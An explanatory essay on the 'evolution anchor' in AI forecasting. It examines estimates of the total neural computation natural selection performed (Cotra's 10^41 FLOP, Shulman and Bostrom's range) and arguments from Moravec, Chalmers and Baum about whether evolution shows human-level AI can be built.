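# The evolution anchor and the total computation performed by natural selection

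## What the evolution anchor is and the terms it uses

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation it might take to train an AI system as capable as a human, based on how much computation natural selection used to produce humans. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer or a plan. Engineers can plan, so the total computation natural selection used, if it could be added up, might serve as a ceiling on what they need. The best-known total, from Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*, is about 10^41 floating-point operations, counting the activity of every animal nervous system from the first neurons to modern humans. OpenAI used just under 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, about a hundred trillion times fewer, according to Bhatia (2026), *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*.

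Whether 10^41 is an upper bound depends on what one counts and what one thinks engineers would have to compute. People who cite the figure often mean different things by it, and some of the confusion comes from the units.

### Amounts, rates and orders of magnitude

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate at which a computer chip or a brain performs it. Multiplying the rate by the running time in seconds gives the amount. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to nearly 10^20 FLOP over the 86,400 seconds in a day.

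Sources constantly mix up totals, in FLOP, and rates, in FLOP/s, and the notation may differ by only one letter. The forecaster Nuño Sempere writes in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the video game Minecraft needs about 500 "GFLOPs" to run. The G stands for a billion and the s for "per second", so this is a rate, 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which can be compared with 10^41 FLOP only after choosing how long the game runs. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt imagined the hardware running for a billion years, which they rounded to 10^16 seconds, and got 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three rarely changes a conclusion here.

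An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^41 and 10^27 differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models grows by a factor of five each year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Several inputs to the evolution anchor are each uncertain by a few orders of magnitude, so people argue over the exponent and ignore the digits in front of it.

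Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI model. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a kind of mass trial and error. A model starts in a random state and makes a guess, such as which words are in a sound recording. It then receives the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that similar guesses come out better. This happens millions of times. Larger models need more compute per guess, and longer tasks need more compute per try.

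By convention, the term covers only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, notes that its figures exclude a company's earlier experiments. This makes the comparison with evolution slightly uneven, because the 10^41 figure includes all the lineages that died out and all the worms that left no descendants. The nearest equivalent in a laboratory would be all of its abandoned experiments. Including them would raise the laboratory's figure, but by far less than fourteen orders of magnitude.

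### From neurons to FLOP

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and, in most animals, sends out a brief electrical pulse if the combined input is strong enough. A synapse is the junction between two neurons. A pulse that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to send a pulse of its own. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength. Experience changes these strengths, which is a large part of how animals learn.

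The steps have a natural translation into arithmetic. Weighting a signal by the strength of a synapse resembles a multiplication, and combining many signals resembles a series of additions. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, consist largely of those two operations, with parameters in place of synaptic strengths. One can therefore estimate a brain's FLOP/s by multiplying the number of synapses by how often a signal crosses each one, and then by the number of operations that each crossing is worth. A human brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. At about one signal a second and a few operations per signal, the product falls near the 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra used. Her brain comparisons draw on a longer study, Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

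The figure estimates how much computation a computer would need to match the brain's useful work, since brains don't perform floating-point arithmetic. It therefore depends on how much of the biology is useful. The true number is higher if chemical detail inside each synapse matters to thinking, and lower if many neurons duplicate one another's work. Ahuja and Schmidt list the translation into FLOP among the assumptions on which the whole anchor rests, and they call the step from FLOP to intelligence "abstract and weird". They still use it. Any comparison between animals and machines needs a common unit, and AI developers already measure computation in FLOP.

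### Natural selection as a search

In computer science, a search is a procedure for finding a good design among a great many possible ones. Natural selection fits this description. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes make offspring differ from their parents, and some leave more offspring than others. Their number of offspring acts as a score, and the rule that assigns the score is called the fitness function. The genes of high scorers become more common, so the next generation varies designs that have already done well. No step requires foresight. Programmers have copied this process in evolutionary algorithms. In its guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI describes her version of evolution as "a really big search algorithm" that eventually stumbled across the human brain.

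In this search, an animal's genes are a candidate design, which can be scored only by growing the animal and letting it live. Its nervous system runs throughout this test. The neural tally, meaning the sum of all computation by all nervous systems over evolutionary time, is therefore the computation used to test candidates. It does not include gene copying. It also leaves out muscles, weather, food and terrain, although no test could have happened without them.

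AI developers mostly train models differently, using gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change with every parameter and then adjusts all of them at once. Natural selection depends on each animal's reproductive success, a single number that combines the effects of everything from its eyesight to its luck with the weather. Karnofsky thinks machine learning can progress much faster than this sort of trial and error, so he calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", meaning that it probably overstates what AI requires.

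### The biological anchors report

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She asked in what year a project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used it to estimate the required computation in six ways, called the biological anchors. According to Epoch AI, the lowest has a median of about 10^28 FLOP and starts from the computation one brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Three others combine the brain's processing power with the amount of computation that neural networks have been observed to need for training. They come to 10^32, 3 × 10^34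 and 10^37 FLOP, depending on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A genome anchor, which gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, comes to 10^33. The evolution anchor, at 10^41, is 10,000 times the next largest, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10%. When she published the estimates, she cautioned that many of her inputs were still poorly known.

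### Three costs under one name

Cotra hypothesizes that training will take about as much computation as all those animal brains performed, because human methods should be "about as efficient as natural selection". This is a best guess that could be too high or too low. Ahuja and Schmidt restate the premise as "at least as efficient", which makes the estimate a soft upper bound. Sempere values the anchor because he thinks that literally rerunning evolution would very likely produce something as intelligent as humans, so the anchor estimates the computation needed by a method that has worked once. He also passes on Misha Yagudin's remark that the report doesn't make clear whether Cotra had a simulation of all evolution in mind.

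These readings involve three different quantities. The first, historical computation, is the amount of computation evolution actually performed. It would be the same if nobody had ever built a computer, but it depends on what counts as computation. The figure of 10^41 covers only nervous systems, and also counting chemical signalling in plants and bacteria would give a larger number.

The rerun cost is the computation engineers would need to repeat evolution on computers until it produced something like a human mind. Nobody had to compute the oceans and predators of the natural environment, but a simulation would have to compute its surroundings. Sempere gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go. Training it required computing the state of the board as well as the workings of the model. Jennifer Lin, whose review of the report Ahuja and Schmidt summarise,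 argues that the simulation should also include bodies, with senses and limbs to connect each brain to its surroundings, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Even then the rerun might fail, because we can't tell from a single success how often evolution would produce intelligence.

The least computation engineers would need by any method cannot exceed what a rerun of evolution would take, provided a rerun would work, because a rerun is one of the methods available. This is the reason for treating the rerun figure as a ceiling. But 10^41 is an estimate of the computation evolution used historically, not of what a rerun would take. Using 10^41 as the cap requires arguing either that simulating the environment and allowing for bad luck would add little computation, or that engineers can search enough more efficiently than nature to offset the addition.

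Evolution produced human-level intelligence, but Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the anchor treats the two as roughly equivalent. A system that automated scientific research might transform the world while lacking much of what selection built into the human brain. In that case, even an accurate estimate of the computation needed to build a human-like mind would be too high for transformative AI.

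Ahuja and Schmidt observe that critics of the anchor seldom say which of the costs they are disputing. Their own table of criticisms mixes claims about different costs. One column of revised anchors includes both 10^45 and 10^60 FLOP. The researcher Ege Erdil reached 10^45 by asking how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported, which bears on the historical cost. The blogger Meandering Moose gave 10^60 as the computation needed to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which belongs to the rerun cost. The table also includes Marius Hobbhahn's objection that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, which is about the building cost. A reader could accept all three claims without contradiction because they concern different costs.

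### The sum

The three costs fit into a single expression:

building cost ≈ (neural tally + environment) × luck ÷ search gain

Cotra defines the historical cost as the neural tally alone. The rerun cost is the sum of the neural tally and the computation for the environment, including bodies, multiplied by the correction for luck. The building cost is the rerun cost divided by the gain from better search.

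The computation needed to simulate the environment is added to the computation done by neurons, so it matters only if it is at least comparable in size. The billion years of Minecraft would take one twenty-trillionth of 10^41 FLOP, which is negligible. If the simulation required 10^60 FLOP, the neurons' share would be negligible instead. In the conversation that Sempere reports, Yagudin offered a rough scale for such errors: an extra 10% is within the model's precision, a factor of ten is a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 is "a disaster".

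Luck multiplies everything inside the brackets, because failed reruns also need a simulated world. If only one in a thousand planets like the early Earth ever produced a species as intelligent as ours, an engineer would expect to need about a thousand reruns. We can't simply infer the odds from our own history, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate that the correction is at most six orders of magnitude, enough to raise 10^41 to 10^47.

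The search gain is the computation natural selection used to reach a result, divided by the computation an engineered method needs to reach the same result. Cotra's "about as efficient" means a gain of one. A gain of a million would reduce 10^41 to 10^35. The gain could be below one if evolution had access to designs that engineers cannot yet reach. Lin takes that possibility seriously because she thinks natural selection searched a far larger space of architectures than AI researchers had in 2020, and that nobody knows how to specify that space.

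The terms are less independent than they appear in the expression. A model that learns from text doesn't need a simulated natural habitat, so this method removes most of the environment term, whereas a better search algorithm would only divide it. An engineer who can inspect a simulated population partway through a run, and restart it from an earlier point when it stalls, both reduces the role of luck and improves the search. Recording that saving under both luck and search would count it twice.

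## The argument that evolution shows human-level AI can be built

Long before Cotra estimated how much computation evolution performed, people argued that evolution shows human-level AI can be built. The evolution anchor adds this estimate to their argument and has the same weak points.

### Moravec's case from the animal kingdom

An early version of the argument appears in Moravec (1976), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford who was trying to make computers see, calculated that they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at such tasks. He blamed much of AI's disappointing progress on this shortfall. He expected success once the computing power arrived, partly because intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates share only a very simple ancestor, something like a hydra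 with a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus in a film he cites worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. Crows, which outwit people fairly often, learn with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, wrote that nature had invented high intelligence several times, "as if to demonstrate how easy it was".

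Moravec drew from this the general rule that if something has evolved, designing something equally good can't be impossibly difficult. He reasoned that nature and engineers face the same problem. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of components, so neither can examine them all, and both build in stages instead. Finding the best setting for 100 two-way switches by trying every combination takes 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. Setting them in ten groups of ten, and finishing each group before starting the next, takes about 10,000. This shortcut works only if each group can be judged on its own. Moravec thought evolution had worked this way, from amino acids through proteins and cells to whole animals, and that human culture does the same thing orders of magnitude faster.

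*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a sceptical response from the computer directory of John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who was Moravec's adviser. The commentator saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". The commentator also argued, in the engineers' favour, that evolution cannot reach every possible design, so the fact that animals think with neurons doesn't show that machines must.

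### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced intelligence of the human level.
2. If evolution did this, humans can produce AI of at least that level before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, such AI will exist before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without forethought, so humans, who have some, should be able to get the same result much faster.

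He considered several objections to the argument: evolution might have had supernatural help, needed a history too complex to duplicate, or been enormously lucky. To answer them, he suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, to specify that evolution produced intelligence by ordinary processes and without extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise easier to accept but the first harder. Almost no scientist doubts that evolution produced human intelligence, but the first premise now also claims that it did so without extraordinary luck, which is an open question.

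In a later reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but he now gave it "a secondary role" because he worried about complexity and luck. He preferred to rely on brain emulation, the idea that a sufficiently detailed computer copy of a human brain would be intelligent.

### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's second premise combines a claim about how hard intelligence is to find with a claim about how good engineers are at finding things. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom separated these claims in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and found that people had been making two different arguments.

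| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
| Shared premise | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. |
| Link to AI | What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably manage it before too long. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection performed. |
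| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long, by some method. | Evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level systems before long. |

"Non-hard" here describes a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and in which most planets with life end up with intelligent species. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a world in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces an intelligent species. Both arguments fail in the second world, and because of the observation selection effect, we can't easily infer from our own existence which world we are in. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this problem weakens the arguments, but not severely.

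Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires an estimate of how much computation natural selection performed. The argument from problem difficulty instead requires a reason to believe that human engineers can produce intelligence, as evolution did.

### Where the confidence in engineers comes from

Shulman and Bostrom warn that this trust in AI researchers can beg the question. Evolution's success is evidence about how hard the problem is, not about AI researchers, so optimism about them needs separate support. More optimism does not always help the argument either, because someone who thinks engineers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution does not need to appeal to evolution.

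Suppose, for illustration, that engineers have a 90% chance of building human-level AI if intelligence was non-hard to evolve and a 20% chance if it was hard. If the evolutionary record raises our confidence in "non-hard" from 50% to 80%, the overall chance of success rises from 55% to 76%. If engineers instead had an 85% chance even in the hard case, the same evidence would raise the overall chance only from 87.5% to 89%. It would also make little difference if engineers had almost no chance in either case. The argument substantially raises the estimate only for people who think engineers can solve the kind of problem evolution solves easily but would fail at the kind it solves by luck.

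In 2010 the evidence from AI research was discouraging. Chalmers acknowledged that pioneers of one AI method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. By 2025 some researchers had changed their minds. Samuel Albanie, in *Reflections on 2025*, recalls spending months designing computer vision systems by hand. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computation beat them, and he came to regard Moravec's 1976 essay as an early statement of the lesson he had just learned. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post that quotes Albanie's essay at length, accepts that computation is necessary but denies that adding more will overcome the limits of language models. Results like the one Albanie describes are the outside support that Shulman and Bostrom asked for. But because they come from AI's own record, the evolutionary argument has less to contribute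 as they accumulate.

### The comparison with flight

Moravec's favourite comparison was with aircraft. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Early designers struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, but "with enough power anything will fly". Once some bad aeroplanes were in the air, engineers could improve them by experiment, and within a few decades aeroplanes had far surpassed birds. Moravec expected computing power to play the same role in AI that engine power had played in flight.

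The comparison with flight is strongest on method. Aeroplanes don't flap, and their designers didn't need to understand the animals that flew first. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, simple engineering calculations suggest that a fly shouldn't be able to leave the ground. They go wrong because they assume the aerodynamics of fixed wings, while a fly constantly tilts and twists its wings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes a parody of a sceptic about flying machines, who argues that evolution needed billions of generations to make a bird, so engineers might also have to evolve their machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers never had to do this, so the amount of search evolution needed to find a design may be a poor guide to how much engineers will need. This applies to 10^41 FLOP as much as to birds.

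The comparison is weaker as evidence that intelligence is easy to find. Flight evolved separately in bats, birds and pterosaurs (Nautilus, *You Don't Need a Big Brain to Fly*, 2025), and also in insects. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we have no example of robustly human-level intelligence evolving more than once. Problem-solving has evolved repeatedly, as in octopuses and crows, but their brains may work in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought. Similarly, the methods that let chess programs beat people at chess were of little use for anything else.

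Power also plays a different role in flight and in computing. More thrust will lift almost any flat object, but more arithmetic is useless without a program that can use it. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed on this point. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy's view that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Chalmers (2010) sided with McCarthy, calling software the biggest bottleneck. Albanie's experience supports Moravec's view, at least for vision, though the system that beat him still needed a learning method that could turn extra computation into better results.

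Flight is also a favorable example, because engineers succeeded at it. When Zimmer wrote, they still hoped to build ships as efficient as dolphins and tiny robots as efficient as flies, although dolphins and flies had evolved long before.

### Possibility, feasibility and dates

Living brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, whatever their origin. The fact that they evolved also shows that a search without foresight can find such a system, at least sometimes and given enough time. Further argument is needed to show that engineers can do the same with the resources they have, and still more to estimate when.

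In 1978, Moravec tried to predict the arrival of truly smart machines directly from the evolutionary record. He estimated that evolution took 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach unintelligent vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach humans. He dated the matching steps in technology to 1920 for electronic switching, 1950 for computers and 1980 for "semi-intelligent machines". At thirty years a step, truly smart machines were due by 2010. The calculation assumes that technology moves ten million times faster than evolution did. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the same ratio for the growth of information-handling capacity in computers and in nervous systems. But the predicted date depends on which events one counts as steps, and there's no reason to expect the time machines take for each step to be proportional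 to the time animals took.

His other forecasts had little to do with evolution. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and he changed his estimate to twenty years. In the mid-1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030, and he later settled on a $1,000 machine by about 2030. He changed his dates as budgets, chip prices and his own estimates of the brain's processing power changed, while the fossil evidence stayed the same.

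All these dates also leave out the computation needed to find a mind. Moravec was estimating when a computer could run a program as capable as a brain. The physicist Steve Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, complained that most analyses of AI and computing power stop there, without estimating what it would take to evolve the brain in the first place.

### Baum's opposing use of evolution

Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, asked that question in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Moravec. Joe Palermo's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the central calculation. Baum treats a genome as a computer program and each creature as one trial of a program. Finding the best n-bit program by brute force takes about 2^n trials. He estimated very roughly that evolution ran through 10^35 creatures on the way to humans; Shulman and Bostrom report his range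 as 10^30 to 10^40. That many trials would be enough to test every program up to about 116 bits long, whereas Baum put the useful content of human DNA at 80 million bits.

Almost no error in the count would change the conclusion, because ten times as many creatures would extend the search by little more than three bits. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum 2008) uses a later figure of 10^44 creatures, which raises the limit only to 146 bits. Shulman and Bostrom object that Baum ignored possible trials on other planets, but a billion billion more Earths would add only 60 bits.

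Evolution must therefore have searched far more efficiently than brute force. Baum imagined a method that could find the best program of n bits in only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 trials, which 10^35 creatures could have supplied. This result is more sensitive to the assumed numbers. At the bottom of Baum's range, there would be too few creatures for the method to work. If all six billion bits of the raw genome mattered, it would need about 10^39 trials, more than even 10^35 creatures could supply.

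Ordinary hill climbing, which keeps a design that works and tests small changes to it, already avoids brute force. Baum thought evolution had gone further and learned how to search. Some genes act as high-level instructions. One, *ey*, in effect means "build an eye here", so evolution can rearrange whole organs without reinventing them. A single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings. When a mutation changes the bones of a limb, the muscles attach to the new shape, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that lacks oxygen. If the genome specified each of these separately, a useful change to the bones would need a matching mutation in every other system. Because of this organisation, a fair share of random mutations produce working variants for natural selection to choose between.

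The number of creatures rules out exhaustive search, but it doesn't show whether evolution was plain hill climbing or whether the genome became good at evolving. The examples from flies and limbs support the claim that the genome became good at evolving. Palermo adds that evolution was never a search for the best program for a fixed set of data, and that it isn't clear whether humans or ants count as fitter.

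The neural tally starts with the first neurons, so it leaves out part of evolution's work if Baum is right that some of the developments relevant to AI came earlier, in the organisation of the genome. The comments on Moravec's essay contain a similar remark, that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps even before sex. Shulman and Bostrom cite the AI researcher Shane Legg for the opposite view, that the important insights lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. If the earlier developments matter, engineers who reran evolution from simulated neurons and a crude genetic code might find that their populations evolved much more slowly than real animals did, and 10^41 FLOP would then be too low.

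Baum called direct attempts to simulate evolution "hopeless", because no computer could compete with 10^44 creatures that each interacted with the real world. He thought writing a mind by hand was hopeless too, since a mind seems to contain many ingenious parts, each of them at least a doctoral project. He still expected AI to be possible, and proposed that people divide the problem into concepts they could name and use automated search to find the code for each one. Hsu took from Baum the advice to "cheat" by copying what evolution had already found, which meant emulating the brain as far as possible.

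### The premise that needs a number

Shulman and Bostrom also doubted that anyone could repeat evolution's search. They estimated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to reproduce the neural activity in a year, while the fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. The gap is 15 to 28 orders of magnitude, which is why they said the argument might require efficiency gains of as many as 30 orders of magnitude. They assumed that hardware improves by a factor of ten every 6.7 years, which amounts to about 15 orders of magnitude in a century.

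More efficient search would have to make up the rest. An engineer could skip much of what natural selection does, and Shulman and Bostrom were confident that this would greatly reduce the computation needed, but they couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5 orders of magnitude, 10, or 25. In the end, they doubted it would be enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed, so the case for AI rested on the argument from problem difficulty.

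Chalmers's reply suggests that engineers need not recreate the whole history of life. An artificial process has to resemble that history only in the respects that lead to intelligence, and it may get there by a quite different route. This is reasonable, but it gives up the guarantee that made the argument attractive. The more closely a process follows what evolution did, the better the evidence that it will work and the more computation it needs. A process that needs less computation therefore has to be judged by its own results.

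Cotra's anchor combines the two arguments. It takes its total from the argument from evolutionary algorithms, but applies that total to whatever training method engineers use, with a search gain of one. The gain of one is a numerical version of the confidence in engineers that the argument from problem difficulty relies on. Even an accurate neural tally can't confirm that the gain is one.

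## How the neural computation of evolutionary history was added up

Shulman and Bostrom published an estimate of evolution's total neural computation in 2012, and Cotra published another in 2020. Both multiply the computation going on in all nervous systems at one moment by the time since nervous systems appeared, but they start from different animals and assign different amounts of computation to each neuron. Their results can't be compared without a conversion, because Shulman and Bostrom's 10^31 to 10^44 is a rate and Cotra's 10^41 is an amount.

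### Cotra's sum

The derivation fills about a page of the full report, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). It comes down to one line:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other life with complex cells. An online database of such splits puts that split at about 600 million years ago.

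The other two inputs describe nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms. Cotra took their number from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a blog post that describes the figures in its summary table as "amateur estimates". The table gives 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, and she used the middle of the range. She based her estimate for the nervous system on *C. elegans*, a closely studied worm about a millimetre long. It has about 7,500 synapses, which at about one operation per synapse per second comes to roughly 10^4 FLOP/s.

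Worms can contribute this much computation because there are so many of them. A human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, does as much computation as 100 billion nematodes. But there are about 140 billion nematodes for each of the world's 7 billion people, so worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s and humans 7 × 10^24. The two totals became this close only recently. Cotra reasons that the human population was far smaller for most of our history, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Ten million people living throughout the roughly 300,000 years of our species would have performed about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of her total.

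Comparing worms with humans leaves out animals with brains of intermediate size, such as insects and fish, which have existed for hundreds of millions of years. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure implies about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The table she used allows for up to 10^19 land arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, at 33 FLOP/s per neuron, they would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the nematodes. The true figure is probably lower because most arthropods are much smaller than fruit flies, but it isn't clear that nematodes perform more computation than arthropods. Sempere, who disputes other parts of the anchor, found it plausible that the smallest and largest brains contribute about equally, though he hadn't looked at the literature.

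Cotra also rounds loosely. Six hundred million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, but a few lines later she refers to about a billion years of evolutionary history, which is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Without the rounding, her inputs give 2 or 3 × 10^41 FLOP, depending on the duration. Elsewhere in the report she estimates that our ancestors performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25, which over a billion years gives about 10^41 FLOP. These differences are small compared with the range for nematodes, which alone allows a total from 10^40 to 10^42 FLOP.

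Cotra used 10^41 as the centre of a very wide distribution for the training compute that transformative AI would require. She allowed for errors in each input, and for human-designed architectures being better or worse than brains. She then multiplied by a further factor, the search gain, centred on one, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards lower requirements. She believed engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways, which would have justified a lower centre. She kept the search gain centred on one partly because the neural tally might be too low. The tally omits the precursors of neurons, and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cotra admitted that letting these errors offset each other felt like "an easy fudge", and that she had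 spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

### Ancestors or all animals

Cotra defines the anchor as the computation in all animal brains, and her number fits that definition, but her word "ancestor" is wrong. She writes that "our ancestors" were collectively performing 10^25 FLOP/s, and that the "average ancestor" had about as much computing power as a nematode. Her figure uses an estimate of 10^21 nematodes alive today, which are not our ancestors. Their line separated from ours more than half a billion years ago, and even among the animals alive then, most left no human descendants. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, also uses the word, giving 10^21 as the number of "ancestors" alive at any time.

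The two counts could differ enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that the populations humans descend from averaged a billion animals at a time, each with a million times the computing power of a nematode. Over 10^16 seconds, they would have performed 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's figure.

On any version of the argument, the smallest defensible count covers the whole of each population in the human line, including the members that left no descendants. Selection works through the difference between animals that reproduce and animals that don't, so a fish that died without offspring was as much a part of that process as one that bred. Likewise, a programmer who runs an evolutionary algorithm has to use computation to score the losing candidates.

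Worms, insects and other side branches belong in the total if it is meant as an upper bound. Evolution ran all these lineages at once, and nobody watching 500 million years ago could have told which one would reach human intelligence. An engineer who simulated a single lineage might pick the wrong one, and would have to allow for several attempts. A count of all animals already includes the lineages that did not lead to human intelligence, so it covers part of the correction for luck. Some of those other species also mattered as predators, prey and rivals, and a rerun would need something in their place.

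Cotra uses the count of all animals as a best guess at how much search it took to find the human brain. The figure looks far too high, partly because nematodes that remained nematodes for half a billion years probably contributed very little to the design of a primate.

### Shulman and Bostrom's sum

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the relevant part of evolution within a year. They first considered counting organisms. If the important steps towards intelligence happened in nervous systems, the world's 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes can be ignored, leaving 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans. They called counting organisms inadequate for estimating computation and counted neurons instead, because most of an evolutionary algorithm's computation usually goes into scoring candidates, and scoring one for intelligence plausibly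 means simulating its brain.

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which they took to make up most of the animal biomass on land. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that each of the 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (small crustaceans) and other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons. All the humans alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 between them, too few to affect the total.

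The animals they name don't include nematodes, which account for Cotra's entire figure. A later count, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2017), includes nematodes and still totals only 10^23 to 10^24 neurons.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much of its biology the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom took their figures from an earlier study of brain emulation:

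- A very simple model of a single neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million.
- A multicompartmental model, which divides each neuron into many connected pieces, needs another three to four orders of magnitude, or 1.2 to 12 billion.
- A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units could need two to three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

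From these inputs and a billion years of evolution, they concluded that the computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s for a year.

### An error at the low end

Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running a billion times faster than real time. With 10^25 neurons, the required speed is 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The most detailed neuron model needs 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which gives a total of about 10^44 FLOP/s, as Shulman and Bostrom reported. But the least demanding model, at 1 FLOP/s, gives 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the 10^31 they reported.

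A total of 10^31 would require either a neuron that takes a thousandth of an operation per second to simulate or a world with only 10^22 neurons. The missing factor of 1,000 equals the number of operations per second in the simple neuron model. The calculation may have subtracted three orders of magnitude for grouping neurons without first multiplying by 1,000, but the paper doesn't show the intermediate steps. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the calculation with the same inputs and range, so the low figure isn't a misprint in the paper.

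Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014), in *What is superintelligence?*, reworked the book's calculation for general readers. They assumed a million operations per second per neuron and got a total of 10^39 per second, but their inputs give 10^40. They seem to have lost the factor of ten by rounding down twice, first when they converted a million operations per second into 10^13 per year instead of 3 × 10^13, and again at the end. They used a per-neuron figure from the middle of the range, so their calculation couldn't have revealed the problem at the bottom of the range.

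The correction helps Shulman and Bostrom's case that even a century of hardware progress would not be enough. At their assumed rate, a century makes computers 15 orders of magnitude faster. That would bring the fastest computer of 2012 just about to 10^31 FLOP/s, but reaching 10^34 would take a computer a thousand times faster still.

### The two sums in the same units

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later advised Cotra on her report, expressed the range in "FLOPSyears" when discussing Bostrom's book in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). One FLOPSyear is the computation done in a year at 1 FLOP/s, or 3.15 × 10^7 FLOP. Christiano estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10^20 FLOPSyears, or 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

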